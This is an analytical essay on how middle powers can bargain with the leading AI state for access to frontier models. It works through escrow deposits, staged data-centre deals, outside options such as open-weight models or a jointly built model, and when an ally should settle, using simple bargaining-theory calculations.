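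She sets out the economics more fully a month later, in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026). She argues that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on each side's alternatives. A factory that runs on one model and its supplier's infrastructure has no alternative, and contracts are almost never enforceable in the long term. In her view, Europe has already overestimated its leverage once, with app stores. Businesses expected fair terms because a store needs apps, but there were two stores and two million apps, so no single app had much bargaining power.

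This is the hold-up problem again, and the bargaining models support her argument. But it has more force against integrating factories than against hosting data centres. Once a manufacturer has rebuilt its production around one model, the developer can raise the price. With a data centre, the host gains the leverage, because the Norwegian government can raise the price of electricity after a developer has paid for a site in Norway. The ally loses much of this leverage if it subsidises the site, because its own money is then tied up.

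The app-store comparison still applies to hosts that bargain separately. If a developer had an equal site in each of 20 countries, a country that closed its site would remove only 5% of the developer's capacity and might lose all its own access. Five hosts acting together could remove a quarter of the capacity. Manufacturers can also protect themselves by designing their systems so that they can replace one model with another, as Leicht recommends. That would answer part of Caffarra's objection, but manufacturers would give up some of the close integration that is supposed to make the partnership valuable.

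### Who can switch the site off, and who can keep it on?

Carnegie Endowment (2026) claims that the countries that host data centres will shape who controls AI, but whether they can depends on what they own. A host government can shut down almost any site because it controls the electricity supply and has a police force. Threatening to do so is useful, but a shutdown may also interrupt the ally's own service. If the leader cuts off the ally, the ally needs to keep the site running, which requires chips, people who can operate them and a copy of the model's parameters (its *weights*).

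Having servers on its territory does not by itself give the ally any of these. According to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Urges German Manufacturers to Adopt AI* (2026), American-owned servers are exposed to the US legal system even in Europe, which worries European firms with sensitive data. Those firms are concerned about subpoenas and warrants, but the US government could presumably also order the servers' owners to stop serving foreign customers.

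| Ownership at the site | What the ally can do after a cut-off |
|---|---|
| American company owns the chips and the weights | Shut the site down, or seize it and face the diplomatic consequences |
| Ally owns the chips, American company owns the weights | Run open models or another supplier's |
| Ally owns the chips and holds a usable copy of the weights | Keep running the current model, without new versions |

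Developers have good reason to refuse to give an ally a copy of a model's weights, because anyone who stole the copy would have the whole product. The US government also has security concerns. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* lists the location, ownership and workloads of foreign sites, and conditions in the host country, as sources of risk. An ally might still obtain a copy for a few defence uses in a heavily guarded building. For ordinary use, owning some of the chips is a more realistic aim. It also gives the ally a lasting benefit up front, since it keeps the chips even if it later loses access to the model.

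### Chips and other assets in escrow

In *escrow*, an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. This is one way to set up the refundable deposit that Quek calls a reducible cost. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could use escrow to reassure adversaries and identify three difficulties, which would also arise with allies.

If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, the leader can behave well until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that can stay in place indefinitely because its owner can keep using it. For example, the United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and operate them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Another option is to return the deposit some years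 after AI passes an agreed threshold, which would give other states time to negotiate or catch up.

Timing is easier when the promise lasts only a few years. In the five-year example, the leader can gain 60 by cutting all four later payments. That gain falls to 45 after it makes the first of them in full, then to 30, then to 15. A third party that held 60 and returned 15 after each full payment would always hold as much as the leader could gain by cheating.

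The parties also have to agree on the size of the deposit, and one large enough to deter cheating is politically difficult. Growth makes this problem worse, as it does for any fixed penalty. If the leader's gain from cheating doubled each year, from 15 in the second year to 120 in the fifth, the total gain would be 225 instead of 60. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the American economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips are a poor choice in this respect, because each new generation makes the old ones less valuable.

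Finally, a leader strong enough to exploit others might be strong enough to take its deposit back. The holder could destroy the assets as soon as it saw a breach, so the leader would have to move against its victim and the holder at the same time. In a dispute with an ally, Washington would hardly need force, because it could threaten the holder with tariffs. Another close ally would therefore be a poor choice of holder, and the injured ally an even worse one. Canada could seize American chips in Quebec, for example, but its government might not dare. The threat of losing the whole deposit could deter a complete cut-off, but no one is likely to destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment over a slow connection, so smaller breaches need smaller penalties.

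Forethought suggests a harsher arrangement for a much later stage. Allies would keep supplying chips in return for access, and would hold kill switches that could destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew that access. Allies would then have something to withhold, but using a kill switch would be an attack on the United States, and Washington would first have to agree to the switches.

### Exchange in small steps

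Without a third party, the two sides can limit their exposure by trading a little at a time. Suppose an ally can host five data halls, each costing it 10 in land and electricity, and wants chips worth 15 in return for each. If it commits to all five halls before it receives anything, it could lose 50. If it approves each new hall only after receiving the chips for the previous one, it never has more than 10 at risk. The ally can easily see a breach, because the chips don't arrive, and can respond by withholding the next hall.

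The deal is weakest at the end, because the ally has nothing left to withhold after the last hall opens, so the developer may not deliver the last chips. If both sides foresee this, they may not carry out the earlier steps either. Having the developer deliver first at every step helps. The ally could then take the chips and refuse to open the hall, but it has little to gain from a quarrel with a partner it will soon need even more.

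The steps also have to be worth the delay to the company. A company that wants a gigawatt within two years will not stop building every few months for an inspection, and it won't pay for a hall whose permit the ally can cancel at will. A sensible compromise would be for the ally to grant long permits for finished halls and withhold permits for later ones until the company has delivered what it owes.

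Small concessions can also add up to a large loss, as in Fearon's model of territorial bargaining. An ally that supplies data or talent in stages should get something durable at each stage, rather than a promise about the next AI model.

### Owning a share of the gains

Forethought also suggests that allies invest billions or even trillions of dollars in the leading AI companies once these list on the stock market, in return for guarantees of access. An ally owns the shares from the day it buys them, and they rise in value if the companies do well. American courts can enforce a shareholder's rights, so the shares are a partial exception to the assumption that nobody can make the leader keep its promises. Washington could tax the dividends or restrict foreign holdings, but doing so would alarm other investors. The guarantee of access has no such protection. A government that owned a tenth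 of a developer could collect its dividends while a licence requirement stopped its ministries from using the developer's models.

Stakes in AI companies are cheapest before anyone knows how valuable they will be. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House now regards the sale as a major strategic loss for Britain. It recommends that governments give themselves the power to block such acquisitions.

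Joint ownership of a model could give an ally more, if each partner held a copy of the weights. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), an Oxford report, says that states face a choice between "dependency and weakness" if they can neither build frontier models nor obtain the hardware to train them.

 

The alternative, named in the Oxford report's title, is to build together. Leicht's *The Moonshot* considers what each member of a group of democracies could bring to such a project. Europe has the largest economy among them, Canada and Britain have technical talent, Japan and South Korea have positions in the chip supply chain, and Australia, Canada and Norway could host the computing. Every partner would also have something to withhold, but Leicht warns that if any one of them left, it could destabilise the rest.

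More broadly, countries could agree on how to share the gains before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win a race that is worth 100 to the winner and 10 to the loser. If both dislike risk, both would rather agree now to take 55 each. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if countries work on them before AI speeds up research. But even if they sign early, the winner will later have to hand over 45, and nobody can force it to.

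It is also rather late for most allies to bargain over who wins the AI race. If winning is worth 100 and losing 10, an ally with a 5% chance of winning can expect 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5 on average, and a leader that cares only about averages would promise it no more than that. There is more room for a bargain where the outcome is still uncertain. Forethought considers it unclear whether the United States or China will develop superintelligence first, so Washington has reason to offer its allies a share of the gains in return for their help. It is also unclear how profits will be split between AI developers and the owners of factories, expertise and brands. German investors could buy shares in American developers while Americans bought shares in German machine makers, so that each would gain something whichever industry earned more. Because the shares would change hands at the start,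 neither side would have to trust the other to pay later.

### Combining the parts

The table applies the four tests to each deal in its basic form.

| Deal | Does the ally gain early? | Will the leader still gain from complying? | Is a breach visible? | What can the ally withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured-access promise | Very little | While the ally is a valuable customer | A cut-off is, throttling often isn't | Its custom |
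| Data centres for access | Only if it owns some of the chips | While computing power is scarce | Mostly, with a parity clause | Electricity and the site |
| Escrow | No | If the deposit exceeds the gain from cheating | Only if the terms define a breach clearly | The deposit, through the holder |
| Shares in a developer | Yes | Usually, because seizing shares scares investors | Yes | Its investment, at a price |
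| Jointly owned model | Yes, if it holds the weights | While it needs the partners' contributions | Usually | Its contribution to the next model |
| Staged exchange | Yes, step by step | Until the last step | Yes | The next step |
| Gain-sharing agreement | No, unless it takes the form of property | Rarely | Only with open accounts | Very little |

An ally could combine several of these deals. It might let an American company pay for a data centre, while the ally approves the site one hall at a time, takes ownership of some chips before each hall opens, and adds a parity clause for everything the company sells. The ally would then have those chips even if the access failed, and the company would have money at stake in the country and a reason to want the next hall approved.

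Only some allies can ask for this much. A country has something to offer if it has spare electricity or a product that the leader can't easily replace. Stanford FSI sees no clear leverage for countries without such assets, and adds that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before suppliers find alternatives. A country with little to offer might get no more than a parity clause and whatever shares it can buy at the market price. It can still choose systems that let it change suppliers, and it should do so before signing, while the developer is competing for its business.

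## How do outside options give an ally bargaining power?

An ally that can change suppliers has an outside option, but the option improves its terms only if it is good enough. An open model that is a year behind the leader's may add nothing to an ally's threat to leave permanently, but it may still help the ally a lot if it keeps hospitals running during a dispute.

### When a threat to leave changes the deal

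Suppose the leader and the ally have 100 to divide and take turns making offers. Delay hurts both equally, so they would normally settle on 50 each. The ally could also leave for good and get 30 elsewhere. The leader can ignore a threat to leave, because the ally would be giving up 50 to get 30. But if the alternative is worth 60, the ally would rather leave than accept 50. The leader then has to offer 60 and keeps 40, which is better than losing the deal.

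By what economists call the *outside option principle*, a party's alternative to a deal changes the split only if it is better than what the party would get anyway, and then the other side only needs to match it. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of an employee who earns £65,001 and threatens to leave for a job that pays £65,000, and whose employer therefore has no reason to offer a rise.

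Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) model this formally in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Let δ be each side's discount factor from one round of offers to the next. Whoever makes an offer has to give the other side only what it could get by refusing and making the next offer itself. If the side making the offer keeps a share *x*, the other side could keep *x* in the next round, which is worth δ*x* now. So *x* = 1 − δ*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the leader offers the ally 47.4 out of 100 and keeps 52.6, and the shares approach 50 each as the rounds get shorter. If the ally can also walk out after refusing an offer, the leader has to match the ally's alternative when it is worth more than 47.4, but an alternative worth less doesn't change the offer.

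An older method counts the alternative in full, whatever its size. The ally first receives 30, the value of its alternative, and then half of the remaining 70, for a total of 65. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two methods in the laboratory and found that the outside option principle predicted the results better. None of these economists wrote about allies or AI, so applying their results assumes that two governments can bargain over a gain much as a buyer and a seller bargain over a price.

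The normal share of 50 also assumes that both sides are equally patient. Muthoo notes that poorer parties are usually more eager to settle and so get less. If the ally would otherwise get only 20 from the leader, an alternative worth 30 would raise its share to 30. An alternative that doesn't raise an ally's share today can therefore protect the ally after power has shifted, as long as the alternative hasn't become worse too.

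### Options that help during a dispute

An ally benefits from an inside option while it is still bargaining. Suppose an agreement with the leader is worth 100 in total. While they negotiate, the ally can run its ministries on older models, which would be worth 20 in total if they never agreed, and the leader earns nothing from the ally. The ally gets its 20 plus half of the remaining 80, or 60. If it had to leave for good to get the same 20, it would settle for 50, just as it would without that option.

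| Value of the ally's alternative | Ally's share if it must leave for good | Ally's share if it benefits during talks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |

Even a small inside option helps because it makes waiting easier. In *Inside Options*, Muthoo (2009) models a seller who gets some use out of an object, such as a house, until it is sold. Stockpiles can also help. Muthoo recalls that Margaret Thatcher's government had the Coal Board build up a year's supply of coal before taking on the British miners' union. For AI, Brookings suggests stocks of advanced chips, software that can move between suppliers, and open-weight models as a fallback. In Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, the investor Anirudh Suri proposes that middle powers share a reserve of computing power, like a strategic oil reserve.

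The leader has an inside option too. If its companies kept earning 10 from the ally during the dispute, the ally's share would fall from 60 to 55.

An alternative too poor to justify leaving can also strengthen an ally's position if talks might collapse for reasons that neither side controls. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, distinguish bargainers who settle out of impatience from those who settle because negotiations might break down. Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, points out that the outside option principle fails in the second case. If the risk of a breakdown is the only reason to settle quickly, an alternative worth 30 counts in full and the ally gets 65. The cut-off of June 2026 somewhat resembled such a breakdown, since Leicht attributes it to domestic worries about cybersecurity and describes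 the effect on allies as collateral damage. An ally that expects more such episodes can benefit from a fallback even if it would never choose to leave the talks for it.

The principle also depends on who can walk out and when. Cunyat describes a model in which either side can leave as soon as the other rejects its offer. Every offer can then serve as an ultimatum, many outcomes become possible, and even an alternative worth nothing can affect the split. Diplomats usually hear a last counteroffer before talks end, so the principle probably fits allies reasonably well, unless the leader is strong enough to issue ultimatums.

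### What an ally could turn to

An ally that loses access to the leader's AI models, or refuses its terms, has four main alternatives. The judgements about whether the leader would believe a threat to use each one are inferred from the bargaining models.

| Alternative | Cost | Delay | Quality gap | Would the leader believe the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on the ally's own servers | Low, apart from chips and staff | Short if the servers are ready | About three to seven months | Yes for office work, much less for cyber defence |
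| Chinese suppliers | Low prices, but a high political cost | Short for software, longer for machinery | About seven months for models, none in some robotics | Rarely for critical systems |
| A model built jointly by allies | About $500 billion | Two years or more | None if the project succeeds | Only after members commit money |
| Slower adoption | Lost productivity, which grows over time | None | The full benefit of the AI not adopted | For months, but hardly for years |

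Open-weight models are the cheapest outside option. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models are so cheap to use that they weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. Open-weight models can also serve as an inside option. Suri argues that a bloc of middle powers able to switch to them would get better terms from both superpowers.

A lag of a few months matters more for some uses than for others. Leicht told Reed (2026) that discovering a new material a few months late makes little difference if a factory then needs 24 months to make anything from it. The delay would matter more if manufacturing sped up, or if the first discoverer could patent the material. In cyber defence, a few months can already matter, so Washington would have good reason to doubt that an ally would give up the best systems for that use.

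Leicht doubts that allies should build a model that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that such a model would help them little if Washington withheld the best systems, and that they would do better to import if it didn't. But he gives little weight to the case in between, where the leader still sells access at a higher price. In that case, an ally's own inferior model limits how much the leader can charge. Leicht grants that such models slightly reduce American developers' leverage.

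Buying services or machines from Chinese companies makes an ally more dependent on them than downloading their models does, because the supplier can then cut the ally off. The Chinese alternative is strongest in industrial AI. According to Brookings, China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. But Brookings expects that regulators, security services and insurers may reject Chinese control of critical processes, such as those in hospitals and power grids, however low the price.

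Switching to China would also put an ally's other ties with Washington at risk. Suppose Chinese services are worth 60 to the ally, but by switching it would lose 25 in defence and intelligence cooperation. The alternative is worth only 35, less than the 50 the leader is offering, so the leader can ignore it.

An ally can also adopt AI more slowly. The loss may be small at first, but it grows as foreign competitors pull ahead. As an illustration, Leicht told Reed that a government that froze jobs in place might keep unemployment at 5% for a year or two and then face 15%. A threat to do without the best AI is therefore less believable the longer it would have to last. But slower adoption does keep other alternatives open. Brookings warns that switching becomes more expensive as data build up in foreign systems and workers learn skills specific to one platform.

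A government can also make a threat more believable by limiting its own ability to back down. Muthoo gives the example of governments that stir up public opinion before international talks so that they can make few concessions. An ally's prime minister might promise voters never to accept a contract without equal access for the country's firms. If Washington had made an incompatible promise to its own voters, the talks could end in stalemate.

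### The price of a jointly built model

The allies' strongest outside option would be a frontier model of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts expected American spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at more than $300 billion and argues that no mid-sized economy could close the gap alone. Leicht estimates that a group of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years, based on items that total between $486 billion and $511 billion.

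| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep political support, such as energy subsidies and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power for the early work, partly rented | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

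For the largest item, Leicht assumes about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, roughly what one major American developer has already scheduled. He assumes the project would serve fewer customers than such a developer but might do more research. He also assumes it could hire about 3,000 technical staff, largely from the American labs, who would bring much of those labs' know-how. Governments would have to pay most of the cost. He warns that his numbers for chips and data centres could be far off, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

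He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if things went well. Every six months of delay in starting would add roughly $100 billion to the price, according to the summary of his interview with Reed. Brookings proposes a narrower effort in industrial AI and still expects it to cost several hundred billion dollars. The European Council on Foreign Relations hopes that research into different approaches could make catching up cheaper. Leicht considers such research a long shot, partly because a developer with more computing power would probably find any new approach first.

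The project would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents. Washington could restrict both, which would reduce the project's value as an outside option until it had its chips and a working model. Leicht proposes protecting the chip supply by threatening to withhold inputs that American chipmakers need.

Even an unfinished alternative can improve the allies' deal, because the leader knows what they will have later. In Cunyat's model, alternatives change over time, and one that becomes attractive in a single later period is enough to affect the split. Suppose both sides are sure that in two years the allies will have an alternative worth 70, after any remaining costs. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, waiting for it would be worth 56.7 to the allies and 24.3 to the leader today. Settling now saves the other 19 of the 100 at stake. If they share that saving equally, the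 allies get about 66. If the alternative takes four years instead, they still get about 63.

In this example, the leader's doubts matter more than the delay. If the leader and the allies give the two-year project only a 10% chance of success, the allies get about 52, barely more than they would get without it. The calculation assumes that the allies can bear the wait and that the leader does not become stronger in the meantime, which an ally of a rising AI power cannot count on.

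### Why members might leave

Suppose five allies start a joint project. If it goes ahead, each can count on 60, either from the joint model or because the leader matches it. If it collapses, each gets 50. To match the project for all five, the leader would have to give them an extra 50 in total. But if the project needs every member, the leader can end it by offering one member 61 to leave, and then give the other four 50 each. That takes only an extra 11. Each member would gain by taking such an offer, and a member that expects someone else to take it has a reason to negotiate first.

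Leicht expects Washington to try this. It might, for example, offer Britain large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and he would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft US State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. The draft would forbid signatories from joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The wording is broad enough to cover a project among allies, but Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

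Each member could pay a deposit that it would lose by leaving. With a deposit of 40, a member would want more than 100 to defect, so buying off even one would cost the leader more than the 50 it would save. A deposit that large would be hard to agree on, but a much smaller one would be enough if the project could survive without some of its members. If it could survive losing two, the leader would have to buy off three. With a deposit of 7, each defector would want more than 67, and the three together would cost the leader over 51 extra, which is still more than the 50 it would save.

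Leicht similarly proposes that members commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in a form they can't take back if they defect. Brookings would give members access in proportion to what they contribute, and would let a supermajority decide on large allocations so that no single country could hold out. It would also have governments promise to buy from the project for years ahead. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, compared with the €10 billion of public money offered for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". A member that left would lose its suppliers' share of those purchases.

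Europe has tried joint projects with and without such ties. According to Brookings, the aircraft maker Airbus had customers who placed binding orders and a company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association but little capital, and no single party was responsible for a product. It never produced a serious competitor to the American companies.

A separate deal is also less attractive because the leader has less reason to keep paying the defector 61 once the joint project has collapsed. A cautious defector should therefore insist on getting most of the payment up front, which makes breaking up the group more expensive for the leader.

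In *The Future's Not Set*, the writer guywj suggests that allies should first bargain together for access, using the supply-chain inputs they control, and build a model only if that fails. Washington could draw members away one by one under either plan, so bargaining first would test whether the group can hold together before anyone spends $500 billion. The proposal's weakness is the delay, since Leicht estimates that a year spent on the test would add about $200 billion to the price of the model.

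### Is an unused alternative a waste?

An ally can gain from building an alternative even if it then signs with the leader, because the alternative can get it a better deal. Suppose the ally spends 5 on an alternative worth 60, and the leader raises its offer from 50 to 60. The ally is 5 better off, even though it never uses the alternative. Britain's atomic bomb arguably earned it better terms from Washington in a similar way. If the ally in the example had instead spent 5 on an alternative worth 45, which it could use only by leaving for good, the leader would still have offered 50 and the money would have been wasted.

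For the two sides together, though, the 5 is a loss. If the ally builds, it ends up with 55 and the leader with 40, so both would do better if the leader paid the ally 57 not to build. But once the ally gave up its project, the leader could go back to offering 50. The ally may therefore build even though both sides would prefer the deal, for the same reason that the potter might dig a worse pit of her own.

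The joint model must meet the same test on a much larger scale. It would cost about $125 billion a year, less than 1% of the EU's annual output even if the EU paid for everything. Leicht proposes that governments own the resulting company and later sell part of it, which could recover some of the money. Better terms from the leader would have to make up the rest, and Washington would offer good enough terms only if it believed the project would succeed.

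A stock of chips and a tested open model are easier to justify because they cost far less and can improve an ally's terms even if the ally would never leave the leader to rely on them. They only help if they are ready before a dispute starts. A hospital that needs a year to switch models, for example, has no inside option during that year.

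## Should an ally settle early or wait?

A government has to stockpile chips, test substitutes and decide whether to sign with the leader before it knows how capable AI will become. If it signs early, it may concede more than it needed to, because a large shift in power might never come. But if it holds out for better terms and the shift does come, it will have to take whatever the leader then offers.

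### The odds at which settling pays

Suppose the leader offers the ally a deal worth 40 today. If the ally waits and no large shift comes, it will get 60, because it will have better alternatives by then and a clearer idea of what its help is worth. If it waits and the shift comes, it will get only 10. Let *p* be the probability of the shift. Waiting is then worth, on average,

60(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 60 − 50*p*.

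Settling is better when 40 > 60 − 50*p*, or *p* > 0.4. So the ally should settle even if it thinks the shift is slightly less likely than not, because waiting gains it 20 if there is no shift and loses it 30 if there is one. A government that dislikes risk would settle at an even lower *p*.

Suppose that in half the cases where a shift is coming, the ally learns this in time to settle for 30. (It can't get the original 40, because the leader can see the shift coming too.) The ally then gets an average of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 when a shift is coming. Waiting is worth 60(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 60 − 40*p*, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the warning always came in time, the threshold would be two-thirds.

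False alarms undo much of this benefit. If the ally also receives a warning in a fifth of the cases where no shift is coming, and settles for 30 each time, then waiting when no shift is coming is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54. The threshold falls back to about 0.41, so the warnings give the ally almost no advantage.

In practice, an ally may get little warning that its position is about to worsen. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) recounts that, less than two weeks before the June 2026 cut-off, Anthropic extended access to its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington later lifted the restriction, so the shift was not lasting, unlike the one in the example. But an ally that had judged its prospects by the generous offer would have been wrong within two weeks.

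The calculation also assumes that the ally receives the full 40. Suppose the leader still owes 20 of it when the shift comes, and then delivers only 5. Settling is then worth 25, and the threshold rises to 0.57. The case for settling early is therefore strongest when the leader delivers most of the deal before the shift.

### Why uncertainty can keep the peace

*Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub, 2017) models states that are unsure how power will shift, whereas most models of shifting power assume that both sides know. These states estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, and they keep updating their estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than the older models predict. A state that suddenly gains an advantage therefore threatens peace less than the usual talk of "windows of opportunity" suggests.

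The two-period model gives a rough idea of why, though it differs from Bas and Schub's model. In its first example, A's chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.2, and no deal was possible because acting at once was worth 1.5 to A, more than peace could be. Suppose instead that the fall happens only with probability *q*, and otherwise A keeps its 0.8. If A makes tomorrow's offer, peace is worth up to 1 + (0.8 − 0.6*q*) + 0.1 to A, so a deal is possible as long as *q* is no more than two-thirds. If B makes the offer, the limit is one-third. A shift that would prevent agreement if it were certain may therefore not prevent it if the parties think it is only likely.

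But keeping the peace does not protect the weaker party. If *q* is one half and A makes tomorrow's offer, A would accept 0.9 today. It ends up with 1.8 if its strength holds and 1.2 if it doesn't, compared with the 1.5 it could have had by acting. An ally that stays on good terms because it is unsure about AI may regret it. Estimates based on past capabilities could also mislead it badly if AI progress broke with the past. However, Bas and Schub's model is about military power and war, not AI.

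Historical evidence gives the idea some support. Bas and Schub report that data on power shifts and interstate wars fit their model. The dissertation *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* measures how uncertain states were at the time about future military power, and finds that large expected shifts provoked war less often when that uncertainty was greater.

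Uncertainty is more dangerous when the rising state can hide what it is doing. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's own decision to invest in its military rather than from economic growth. In their model, if a rival can see the investment, its threat of preventive war deters the rising state from investing, and peace holds. If the rival might miss the investment, the rising state may try to finish a weapon before the rival notices. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

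Suppose a state gains 30 by arming in secret but loses 70 if its rival finds out and attacks. It will arm whenever the chance of discovery is below 30%, so it will arm if the rival discovers only a fifth of secret programmes. A rival that discovers all of them never has to attack, because the state has no reason to arm.

An ally can't see the leader's unreleased models either, but it doesn't threaten war. Debs and Monteiro's peaceful result depends on that threat, so the leader would have no reason to slow down even if its allies could see everything. Openness would still help an ally decide when to settle. Secrecy could cause a milder version of the mistake that leads to an attack, such as paying for an independent AI system to guard against a breakthrough that hasn't happened.

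Bas and Coe model a state that watches another's nuclear programme but sees its progress imperfectly. Without a deal to stop the programme, the state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. It may attack too late, or attack a programme that was far from success. An ally that plans to wait for a warning is following much the same strategy and runs the same two risks, though with less severe consequences.

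### Waiting for a new president, and stalling

The AI leader's government may change before its power does. The American broadcaster PRI (2021) illustrates a study by Schub with two rivals, Mordor and Narnia. Narnia spends a lot on its military, so Mordor pays heavily to keep the peace. PoliSciData's summary of the study explains that such costs leave fewer settlements that are better than war. But if Narnia often changes its leader, Mordor can hope that the next one will be easier to live with. Schub found that when military spending was high, frequent changes of leader in a rival state made a state less likely to start a war.

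An ally may similarly wait for the next American president in the hope of a better offer. Suppose the current president offers 40, and the ally thinks the next is equally likely to offer 40 or 60. Waiting is then worth 50. But if the United States grows strong enough by then to reduce either offer by 15, waiting is worth only 35, and the ally would do better to accept 40 now. Frequent elections make waiting more tempting, as well as making American promises hard to trust, but waiting is more dangerous when AI advances quickly.

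The leader may also choose to wait. The dissertation includes a model in which a rising state stalls negotiations while it grows stronger, and the declining state tolerates this because it can't tell deliberate delay from ordinary delay. Long delays should make the declining state more suspicious. Suppose an ally initially sees a 20% chance that Washington is stalling. A stalling government lets talks run past six months 80% of the time, and a busy one does so 10% of the time. If six months pass without an agreement, the ally should raise its estimate to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or two-thirds. When talks begin, an ally could reasonably set a deadline after which it will start spending on alternatives.

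### When the two sides disagree about AI

The leader has its own estimate of *p*, which may differ widely from the ally's. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier laboratories think superintelligence is possible within three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical. He adds that knowledge of what the models can and can't do is mostly inside those laboratories. The leader's companies may therefore have good grounds for an estimate that officials in Rome or Ottawa find absurd.

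Suppose the two sides will have 100 to divide if they wait. Without a shift, the ally gets 60 and the leader 40. With one, they get 10 and 90. If they start cooperating now, they gain another 10 between them, for instance because data centres open sooner. The ally, which puts the chance of a shift at *a*, will accept no less than 60 − 50*a*. The leader puts the chance at *b* and expects 40 + 50*b* from waiting, so it will give the ally at most 110 − (40 + 50*b*) = 70 − 50*b*. They can agree only if

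*b* − *a* ≤ 0.2.

| Ally's estimate | Leader's estimate | Least the ally accepts | Most the leader gives | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50 | 60 | Yes |
| 70% | 70% | 25 | 35 | Yes |
| 20% | 40% | 50 | 50 | Only just |
| 20% | 70% | 50 | 35 | No |
| 70% | 20% | 25 | 60 | Yes |

If both sides agree on *p*, a deal is possible whatever its value, though the terms vary widely. If both put it at 50%, the range of possible deals runs from 35 to 45, and the offer of 40 lies in the middle. They can't reach a deal if the leader's estimate of *p* exceeds the ally's by more than 20 percentage points, which is the gain from settling early (10) divided by what the ally would lose in the shift (50). If early cooperation added 20 instead of 10, the limit would be 40 points.

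Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that most middle powers are roughly in the situation described in the table's fourth row. They don't realise how much they will need American AI, so they won't make the large and lasting concessions Washington would want in return. He compares negotiating with them to travelling back to 2015 to sell Nvidia shares, when buyers existed but would not have paid a price that reflected the company's future growth. He predicts that "we just end up with no deal", and that AI spreads much less widely than it might have.

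Leicht's main evidence is how governments reacted to the Biden administration's diffusion framework, a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and limited exports of advanced chips accordingly. It put India in the second tier and divided EU members, which threatened any joint European computing project. Yet he saw no serious response at the highest political levels. Only the United Arab Emirates negotiated hard, with money for chips and energy to run them, and got the rules changed.

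This evidence is weaker because the Trump administration rescinded the framework, so a government that ignored it avoided a fight and lost little. Leicht also wrote before the restrictions of June 2026, though he correctly identified controls on foreign access to models as an obvious next step. He doubted that any single piece of news would alert the middle powers, but by October Winter-Levy and colleagues described foreign governments as "scrambling to respond". They add that many have still made no serious moves, so the middle powers have probably caught up more in awareness than in action.

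Telling the ally more about AI would help only if the ally believed it. In the example, the ally's lowest acceptable price falls from 50 to 25 if the leader persuades it that the chance of a shift is 70% rather than 20%. Any leader would want that lower price, so it has a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true. European policymakers have told Leicht that visits from the heads of AI companies made them more suspicious, because they took the claims for salesmanship. He would prefer the message to come from American foreign policy and security officials, whom allies trust more. But those officials would also gain if an ally lowered its price, so tests that the ally runs itself should be more persuasive.

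Theorists of war call a related problem mutual optimism. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) treats it separately from power shifts and commitment problems. With AI the problems overlap, because the two sides may disagree about the power shift.

The ally and the leader can still reach a deal if its terms depend on who turns out to be right. Suppose the leader pays the ally 15 now and promises another 50 if no shift has come by an agreed date. If there is no shift, the ally gets 65 and the leader 45, compared with 60 and 40 from waiting. If there is a shift, the ally gets 15 and the leader 95, compared with 10 and 90. Each side gains 5 in either case, so both should accept, whatever they believe about AI. The promise is also fairly credible, because the second payment falls due only if the ally is still strong enough to insist on most of it.

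Such a deal needs a test of whether the shift has come, and neither side should be able to manipulate the result. An independent measurement of how far the best open models lag behind the leader's could serve as the test. The deal also gives the ally very little if the shift does come. A government that doubts the shift will come may not mind this when it signs, but the deal won't protect it if it is wrong.

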